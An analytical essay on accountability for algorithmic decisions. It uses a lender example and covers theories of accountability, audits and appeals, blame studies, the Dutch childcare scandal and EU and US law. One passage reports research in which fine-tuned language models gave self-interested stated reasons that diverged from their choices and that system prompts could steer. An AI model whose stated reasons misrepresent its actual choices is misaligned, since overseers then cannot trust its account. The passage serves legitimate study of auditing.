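*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about European Union institutions, describes accountability as a relationship between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor has to say what it did and defend it, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required. A lender that publishes a brochure about its model has not given an account in this sense, because it chose what to include, addressed nobody in particular and does not have to take questions.

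Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, usually cannot enforce her recommendations, but parliament can put pressure on a minister who ignores them. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence. The forum need not impose any consequences, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only passing on information.

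Forums also differ in what they want to know, so one account will rarely satisfy them all. A court asks whether the lender broke the law, a banking supervisor may ask whether the lender managed its risks, and a customers' group may ask whether the lender treated people decently.

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) uses Bovens's definition of accountability to organise research on algorithms from 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018. The review divides the possible actors into those who decide what a system should do, those who develop it and those who use it. It separates giving information from the discussion and the consequences that should follow, because a process can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a lender might send its regulator thousands of pages and never be questioned about them.

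Wieringa's main point about explanations is that even a fully transparent model does not show who judged it good enough to use, or why. Our lender's model rejects 10% of the good payers in group A and 30% of those in group B. An explanation of how the model works cannot show whether somebody at the lender accepted those rates or never checked them.

| Part | At the lender | What an explanation of the model supplies |
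|---|---|---|
| Actor | The lender, one of its managers or the firm that built the model | Nothing, since it identifies inputs and not people |
| Forum | A court, a regulator or an ombudsman | Nothing |
| Account | Why the lender refused this applicant, why it uses this model and why it chose this cut-off | Part of the answer about the applicant |
| Questioning | The forum demands files and test results and interviews staff | Something to ask about |
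| Judgement | The forum decides whether the lender acted wrongly | Evidence, but no standard to judge it by |
| Consequences | Compensation, a fine or an order to change the model | A hint about what to change, but no power to order it |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) lists four factors that mock jurors consider for each party in a case of harm by AI: whether the party contributed to the harm, intended it, should have prevented it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. A SHAP chart bears mainly on the first factor. But if the lender had a chart showing that its model relied on sex, and kept using the model for a year, the chart also shows that the lender could have acted. An explanation may therefore be most useful to a forum when the lender received it before the harm and ignored it.

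Accountability also differs from responsibility, liability and transparency. Responsibility can mean a duty to see that something goes well, or blame because it went badly. A developer who carelessly mislabelled the training data is to blame even if no forum ever calls her to account, while a minister may have to answer to parliament for the mistake of an official she has never met. Liability is a legal obligation to pay or suffer a penalty, and a lender can settle a claim without explaining anything. Transparency makes information available but doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on language models, describes transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence" and found that writers often treat these ideas as interchangeable.

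### Why AI makes it harder to find someone to answer

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, argues that machine learning has made these barriers worse.

Many people contribute to an AI system, so it is hard to tell whose conduct caused a harm. One company may train a general-purpose model, another may adapt it to credit data, and the lender may choose the cut-off for approval. If the lending decisions are biased, the first company can say that it never meant the model for lending, and the lender can say that nobody warned it.

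Governments have the same problem, and Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member of the group, or each individual for her own part. Courts often choose the organisation because then they do not have to establish who did what. Judging individuals by their contributions is fairer but requires much more evidence. An applicant's lawyer would normally sue the lender and leave it to recover the money from its supplier.

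Another barrier to accountability is that errors can look inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that is 94% accurate. Whenever it misses a tumour, its developers can say the case was one of the expected 6%, so nobody has to admit fault. The lender could say the same about any applicant it refuses who would have repaid. But someone decided that the expected error rate was acceptable, and a forum can ask that person to justify the decision even if no one could have foreseen the particular mistake.

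When something goes wrong, people blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software companies keep the rights to their products but use licence terms to refuse liability for them. Explanations might help trace an error to an input, but they don't change those licence terms.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning create a "responsibility gap". As *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* summarises his argument, we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully do either, so it may cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

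A post-hoc explanation does little to close this gap, because it arrives after the output. Explanations could give developers some foresight if they studied them before releasing the model. But 4TU's *Responsible AI development, are explanations enough?* points out that engineers who understand a system and can alter it may still not know what they owe to the people it affects. The paper describes four gaps, in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and people's awareness of their own duties, each with different causes.

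In 2015, the philosopher Deborah Johnson replied to the idea of a gap by arguing that one can arise only if people choose to build and use systems without arranging for anybody to answer for them. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, compares algorithms with bridges. When a bridge collapses, investigators may find that a beam failed, and then ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineers specified the wrong size or the operator allowed too much traffic. They can answer because each of these activities has accepted standards. Johnson thinks algorithms mostly lack such standards, including for how to choose training data and when a model is accurate enough.

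On this view, the remedy is to assign duties in advance. If a manager has accepted the duty to ensure that the model does not discriminate against women, and an audit finds that it does, she cannot escape responsibility by saying that its behaviour surprised her. The lender cannot predict which good payers it will refuse, but it can predict that it will refuse some, measure how many, and decide who must answer for those refusals. Employers already answer for much of what their employees do, even when they could not have predicted it.

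This reply works better for accountability than for blame. A lender can agree to compensate people for errors it could not have prevented, even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for them. Assigning a duty can also be unfair. If the manager has no authority to change or withdraw the model, the lender has only chosen in advance who will be blamed for the model's errors.

### Records, audits and appeals

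A forum needs evidence about people's choices as well as the model's behaviour. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* recommends a framework called reviewability, in which an organisation keeps records from the moment it decides to commission a system. The lender would record who asked for the model, what problem it was meant to solve, which data the developers used and who approved the cut-off. Wieringa adds that tests of earlier versions can be very informative. For example, the lender might have tested a model that refused 15% of the good payers in group B, but chosen the one that refuses 30% because it was more profitable. The test results would then show that the disparity was the lender's choice.

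A useful log entry for an individual loan decision would contain the applicant's data, the model's version and score, and what the loan officer did. The version matters because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues note, suppliers update their systems after release, so a regulator may inspect a different version from the one in use a week later. Without a log, the lender might run an old application through a new model and unknowingly give the applicant the wrong reason for her refusal.

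Auditors check whether the records are true and whether the results are acceptable. One method, taken from research on housing discrimination, has two people who differ only in one trait, such as ethnicity, apply to the same landlord. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes how researchers have adapted this method to algorithms by testing them with real or simulated users. Kun also reports a review of 435 tools for auditing AI, which sorts them by stage, starting with discovering that an AI system is in use.

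The lender's own auditors can read its files and talk to its staff, but they depend on it for their jobs. Outside auditors are more independent, but they may see only what the lender shows them or what they can learn by testing the system. Neither group can usually fine the lender or order it to stop, so an audit needs a regulator, a court or at least an interested public to act on it. Kun observes that makers of network equipment submit to testing because customers won't buy devices that don't work together, and that car companies accept vehicle inspections because the law requires them. He thinks neither pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

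An appeal lets the applicant start the process herself. Some laws entitle her to an explanation, which may help her decide whether to appeal, but the result depends more on who hears the case. Chaturvedi and colleagues criticize the literature for calling for human oversight without specifying who reviews a decision, what evidence they see and what authority they have to overrule it. A reviewer who sees only the score and chart that the first officer saw will probably reach the same conclusion, but new payslips and the authority to approve the loan could lead to a different one.

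Appeals also produce information about the model. If 40% of appeals from group B succeed but only 10% from group A, the lender has a reason to investigate. But the applicants who appeal are unlikely to be typical, and those who do not appeal may have been treated just as badly.

There is little evidence about how well accountability mechanisms work. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers have argued for most of them without measuring their effects, and that the field has no shared way to measure oversight or redress. The main argument for records, audits and appeals is that they supply parts of accountability that explanations lack.

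### Whether explanations shift the blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* makes a stronger objection to premise 5. Post-hoc explanations could lead people to blame the wrong party, such as the AI system. When we blame people, we respond partly to their reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem to have acted intentionally. Explanations can also make a system seem more capable than it is, and people tend to blame those they think could have prevented a harm.

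The other candidate is the decision subject. A woman who is refused a loan has no say in the lender's formula and may have no way to earn more. But if the lender tells her that it would have approved her on an income of £44,200, she may seem to have had control over the result and failed to use it. The paper warns that companies could exploit both effects, since they choose which explanations people see.

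The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites research showing that people blame AI systems, including a study in which they blamed AI systems and human judges about equally for bail decisions. Other research it cites shows that people rely too much on systems that give explanations. These findings make the prediction plausible, but the paper reports no experiment testing whether adding an explanation moves blame onto the system or the applicant.

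*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), by three of the same four authors, reports such a test in three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, simple explanations did not change how much people blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, because it cited race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more but did not blame the system more. This is the opposite of scapegoating the machine, and it gives premise 5 some support, since a revealing explanation directed blame at people who could answer for the decision.

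Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, also found no sign that explanations make people blame AI more. In their first study, explanations reduced the blame. In a follow-up, how much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the mistake and was able to.

That second finding does not resolve the worry about decision subjects. A counterfactual explanation might make it seem that an applicant could have prevented her own refusal, but Lima and colleagues measured blame only for the system, its developers and its users. These experiments also do not show what happens when a company designs its explanations to deflect criticism.

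Companies may find it easier to shift blame to other people than to software. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people held developers causally responsible even when the AI played the main role in causing harm. Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user's causal responsibility but hardly changed their ratings of the AI's. If this holds outside the laboratory, a lender would deflect more blame by pointing to its supplier than by pointing to the model. However, all these studies measure opinions, and a forum with legal powers can hold the lender to account whatever the public thinks.

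### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

Kun illustrates accountability with Magna Carta, which in 1215 set up a forum of 25 barons to watch over the king of England. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force. Kun argues that there is no accountability without sanction, and that today's AI is often unaccountable because people cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it.

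He sometimes describes the AI as the agent that must answer, but his practical proposal is for a forum to question a responsible party about the AI. Johnson holds more firmly that an algorithm cannot be the actor, because it cannot have obligations, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Language models have weakened one part of this argument, since anyone can now question them and get fluent replies. But a model loses nothing if a court condemns it. Its owner can retrain it, which may well prevent further harm, but retraining is a repair, much like replacing the beam in Johnson's bridge.

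In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as a "proxy actor" and the reasons it states as its account. They present this as a method for auditors and say it does not imply that the model bears moral responsibility. They trained versions of three models on examples that either followed or broke norms of fairness, then gave them 100 dilemmas. In one type of dilemma, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner and must either reveal or conceal it.

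After training on norm-breaking examples, the models' stated reasons for their choices shifted from safety to self-interest. An auditor who had logged those reasons could therefore have found evidence pointing to the training data. But the stated reasons also diverged systematically from the choices, and a deployer could bring out or suppress the self-interested reasoning through instructions in the system prompt.

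Nguyen and colleagues accept that stated reasons may not be the real ones, but reply that a forum always judges the explanation an actor offers, because it cannot see into anybody's mind. This is true, but a forum also checks a person's explanation against documents and witnesses, and a person who lies to a court risks punishment, which a model does not. The deployer can also change the model's explanation by rewriting its instructions, so a lender could shape the only evidence the forum has.

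A model's stated reasons are better treated as a record than as an account. If a regulator asks why a lender refused an applicant, and the lender hands over a paragraph that its language model wrote, the lender has only produced a document. It gives an account when it adopts those reasons as its own and accepts the consequences if they are false.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked afterwards whether they had qualified. From 2013 its benefits office gave each application a risk score using a model trained on past applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no reasons for a high score.

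A parent under suspicion could lose her benefit at once. If she had made a small mistake, or could not prove that she had paid her full share of the fees, the office often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many from immigrant families, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes and savings. The authorities placed more than 1,000 children from affected families in care, according to Statistics Netherlands, but its count does not show how many of those placements resulted from the debts.

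Several forums examined what had happened:

| Forum | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | Reported in 2017 on the harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation | The first payments came more than two years later |
| Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes | Upheld the demands for full repayment for years, then changed course in October 2019 | The office had to consider whether a demand was proportionate |
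| Data protection regulator | Found in July 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory | A fine of €2.75 million in December 2021 |
| Parliament | Published an inquiry in December 2020 that criticised ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself | The government resigned in January 2021 |
| Public prosecutors | Decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation | No criminal trial |

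The consequences fell unevenly. The government resigned two months before a scheduled election, and the same prime minister led the next government. One part of the state paid the fine to another. Bovens had noted in 2007 that Dutch law allowed prosecutors to bring criminal cases against local public bodies but not against organs of the state. Parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full settlement.

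An accurate explanation of the model could have shown officials that nationality was raising people's scores, and someone might have objected sooner. But the people who built the model already knew that nationality was an input, because they had included it. The regulator established that it was an input by using its legal powers to investigate the office.

Much of the harm also came from causes other than the model. The office demanded full repayment because it read the law strictly, and the court had endorsed that reading. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childcare agency. When parents asked what they had done wrong, some received files with page after page blacked out. They needed unredacted files and a court willing to question the repayment rule more than they needed an explanation of how the model produced a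 score.

Forums also did not always need to understand a system before judging it. In 2020 another Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a separate government system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to check. The court treated the lack of an explanation as a failing of the state. Under Premise 5, people must understand a model before they can hold its owner to account, but a forum with enough power can require the owner either to explain the model or to stop using it.

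### The strike on a school in Minab

In a more recent case, the public still does not know who should answer for what. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part,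 if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. An explanation of the software's output might show whether it recommended the school as a target, but investigators would also need records of who received the warnings, who approved the strike and what they knew about the age of the intelligence.

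## How law ties the four properties together

Courts and regulators can hold a lender accountable for its decisions only if the law gives them the power. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also given applicants some rights, several of which begin with an explanation. The table lists the main rules on automated decisions as they stood in early December 2026. The dates for the EU's AI Act are those that apply to credit scoring.

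| Rule | What it requires | Property it mainly serves | Who can enforce it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information, on request, about the logic of an automated decision | Explainability, transparency | Data protection authorities, and the applicant in court | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, and a chance to contest them | Accountability, procedural fairness | The same | Yes |
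| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions from the developer that let the lender interpret the system's output | Transparency, explainability | National market surveillance authorities | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can effectively oversee | Accountability | The same | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights before first use | Accountability, fairness | The same | From 2 December 2027 |
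| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking synthetic content | Transparency | Mostly the same | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision | Explainability | The same, after a complaint | Formally yes, with doubtful effect |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit, and no discrimination | Explainability, fairness | Federal regulators, and the applicant in court | Yes |
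| New York City Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit of hiring tools, with published results | Transparency about fairness | Mainly a city department | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, records and human review | Transparency, accountability | The state attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |

### Scores and decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information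 about the logic involved". Data protection authorities can order an organisation to comply and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The person can also sue for compensation.

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", which seemed to leave a gap. Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. The lender could say its own staff had made the decision, and the agency could say it had only supplied a number.

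The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. He asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of his data (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*).

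The Court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the duties in Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. This is sensible, because the agency knows how the score works and the lender may not. But national courts still have to decide how much reliance is enough, and a lender whose officers often depart from the score might fall outside the rule. Michalsons, a law firm, reports that the man's case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed the scoring.

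### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman, whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. It had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and it told her nothing more after losing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the agency had done enough, so CK had to go to court herself.

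The information the agency had given CK also seemed to be untrue. It had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to the refusal. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the agency should at least disclose the data it had used about CK, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so CK could check the agency's account.

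The CJEU held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the organisation used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation must meet this duty even if its system is complicated.

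The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. If our lender operated in the EU and its formula used euros, it could tell the applicant who earns €40,000 that €44,200 would have been enough. A chart of SHAP values would be harder to defend because, even if it were correct, most applicants could not interpret it without knowing whom the lender had compared them with.

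The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. To check it, someone has to compare the explanation with the model, and an organisation may object that this would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU ruled that the organisation must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not permit such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

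This arrangement is a reasonable answer to the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, because the regulator can examine the formula without publishing it. But it works only if the regulator has the time and expertise to examine it. CK's experience is not encouraging, since more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favour and the CJEU's ruling, after which her case returned to the court in Vienna.

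### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before these rulings, lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, predicted that the new law would in effect create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the law explicitly mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, part of its introductory text, which is not binding on its own. Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but not explanation. They read Article 15 as requiring general information about how a system works, which an organisation could write before making any decisions about individuals.

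Selbst and Powles (2017) took the opposite view in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

The CJEU largely adopted this second reading, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It used recital 71 to interpret the binding text of Article 15. The right therefore exists, and it covers the individual result as well as the general method. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were still correct that the right has narrow limits. It applies only to decisions under Article 22, so a lender can avoid it by giving a loan officer real influence over the decision. The Court also did not settle how much detail an explanation needs, and no applicant is automatically entitled to see the formula.

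### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act regulates systems by risk, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The main reasons given in the amending law are that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

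Article 13 is one of the postponed rules. It requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks, and explain how people can oversee it and keep logs. A lender that buys a model would therefore learn much more about it than many buyers do now. This information goes to the lender, so the refused applicant would not receive any of it directly.

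Article 14, also postponed, requires a system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Among other things, they must be able to interpret and override its output and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. That awareness may not be enough, because in the experiments on loan applications and hospital patients, explanations often failed to help people reject a biased model's advice. A lender could therefore satisfy the design requirement and still have loan officers who miss the model's mistakes.

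Under Article 27, public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists what the assessment must cover, including who will be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how the organisation will handle complaints. The lender would send the results to the market surveillance authority, which could later ask why the lender had ignored a risk it had identified. The Omnibus postponed this duty too, and lets organisations reuse relevant parts of the assessment they already make under the GDPR.

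Some lenders may avoid these duties for much longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender that introduced its model in November 2027 and left the design alone could keep using it without meeting Articles 13, 14 and 27. It would have to judge whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change.

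Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever a system's level of risk. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text. Those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The disclosure duty helps people who talk to a bank's chatbot, but not applicants scored by a model they never interact with. A separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has been postponed.

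The Omnibus made it easier to measure fairness. The GDPR normally forbids organisations to process special categories of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. A lender may now use data on ethnicity to compare refusal rates if no other data would do and the lender meets conditions such as limiting access to the data and deleting it afterwards. However, the new article does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

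### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

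Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer considered a score together with other facts. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, infers in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR right does. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues partly for this reason that the new right may have limited practical effect.

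The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 86. It delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally existed since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right. Even if she is correct, the exception for older systems may exempt an unchanged model.

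The first cases may not resolve this. In *'YETTEL BULGARIA' EAD v FB* (2025), a Bulgarian court asked the CJEU about Article 86. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a telecoms company was suing a customer over unpaid bills, and he objected to its automatic calculation of fees. The case is an unpromising test because calculating phone bills is not among the uses in Annex III. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither this case nor a second one could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86, and that both had problems besides timing.

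BEUC wants the European Commission to publish guidelines that connect the explanation to enforcement. A consumer would first ask for an explanation and, if it suggested that the deployer had broken the Act, complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. But an applicant could recognise a breach only if the explanation covered matters such as data quality and human oversight, which goes well beyond the main reasons for refusing her application. The penalties are also uncertain. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of certain articles, but these don't include Articles 27 and 86, so penalties for breaching those two depend largely on national law.

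### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before Europe debated a right to explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so the European disputes over "solely" and "high-risk" do not arise.

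The reasons a lender gives can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to say how a factor counted against them. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at their address long enough.

Under the commentary, lenders can also choose the reasons in different ways. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose a US lender uses our formula with the amounts in dollars. The applicant earns $40,000 and has missed one payment. People who only just qualify average $45,000 in income and one missed payment, while all applicants average $30,000 and half a missed payment.

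| Comparison group | Her income, in points | Her missed payment, in points | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | −0.25 | 0 | Income |
| All applicants | +0.5 | −0.4 | Missed payments |

Both notices would comply with the law, which requires accurate reasons but lets lenders choose which ones to give. Both would describe a factor that the model used, but the first would lead her to look for better pay and the second to pay her bills on time.

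If the lender relied on a credit report when it refused her, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to know which agency supplied it and to get a free copy. She can dispute any errors, and the agency must usually investigate within 30 days. She can also sue a lender that sends no notice or discriminates against her. Courts can award actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case.

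### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

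The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law requires transparency about one definition of fairness but relies on candidates, the press or other anti-discrimination laws to hold employers accountable for the results.

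For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough role in decisions for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law, uses no such software, or has concluded that its software is exempt.

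Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relies largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% did not reach the right place. Candidates rarely know software rejected them, so a system that waits for them to complain will miss most violations. Penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

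### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out annual impact assessments. xAI challenged the law in court, and LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement at the joint request of the parties. The legislature then passed a replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026.

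Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes what remains as a narrower set of rules on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Colorado has therefore kept the duties that serve transparency and accountability and left fairness to general anti-discrimination law.

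ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the state's new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A person who receives a poor explanation cannot sue under it. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law takes effect the same day unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

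### One refused applicant in Europe and America

Suppose the woman with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment applies to a lender in the EU, a similar woman applies to one in the United States, and both lenders refuse. How an explanation can help either woman depends on what went wrong.

The missed payment might be a mistake in her file. In the EU, she can use the GDPR to request her data, see the error and have it corrected. In the United States, the refusal notice identifies the agency that supplied the report, and she can dispute the entry. In both places the explanation leads to a remedy, as premise 5 predicts, although seeing the file matters more than understanding the model. The remedy is a corrected record. She may still have to apply again, and neither lender has to give her a loan.

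The file might instead be accurate, and the model wrong about her. Perhaps she missed the payment while she was in hospital and would repay a new loan. In the EU she can contest a fully automated refusal and ask a person to consider her circumstances. For the loans it covers, a newer law, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, requires national rules that let consumers obtain an explanation and a human review when a credit assessment involves any automated processing. These rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026 and should help applicants covered by neither the GDPR's right to contest nor Article 86.

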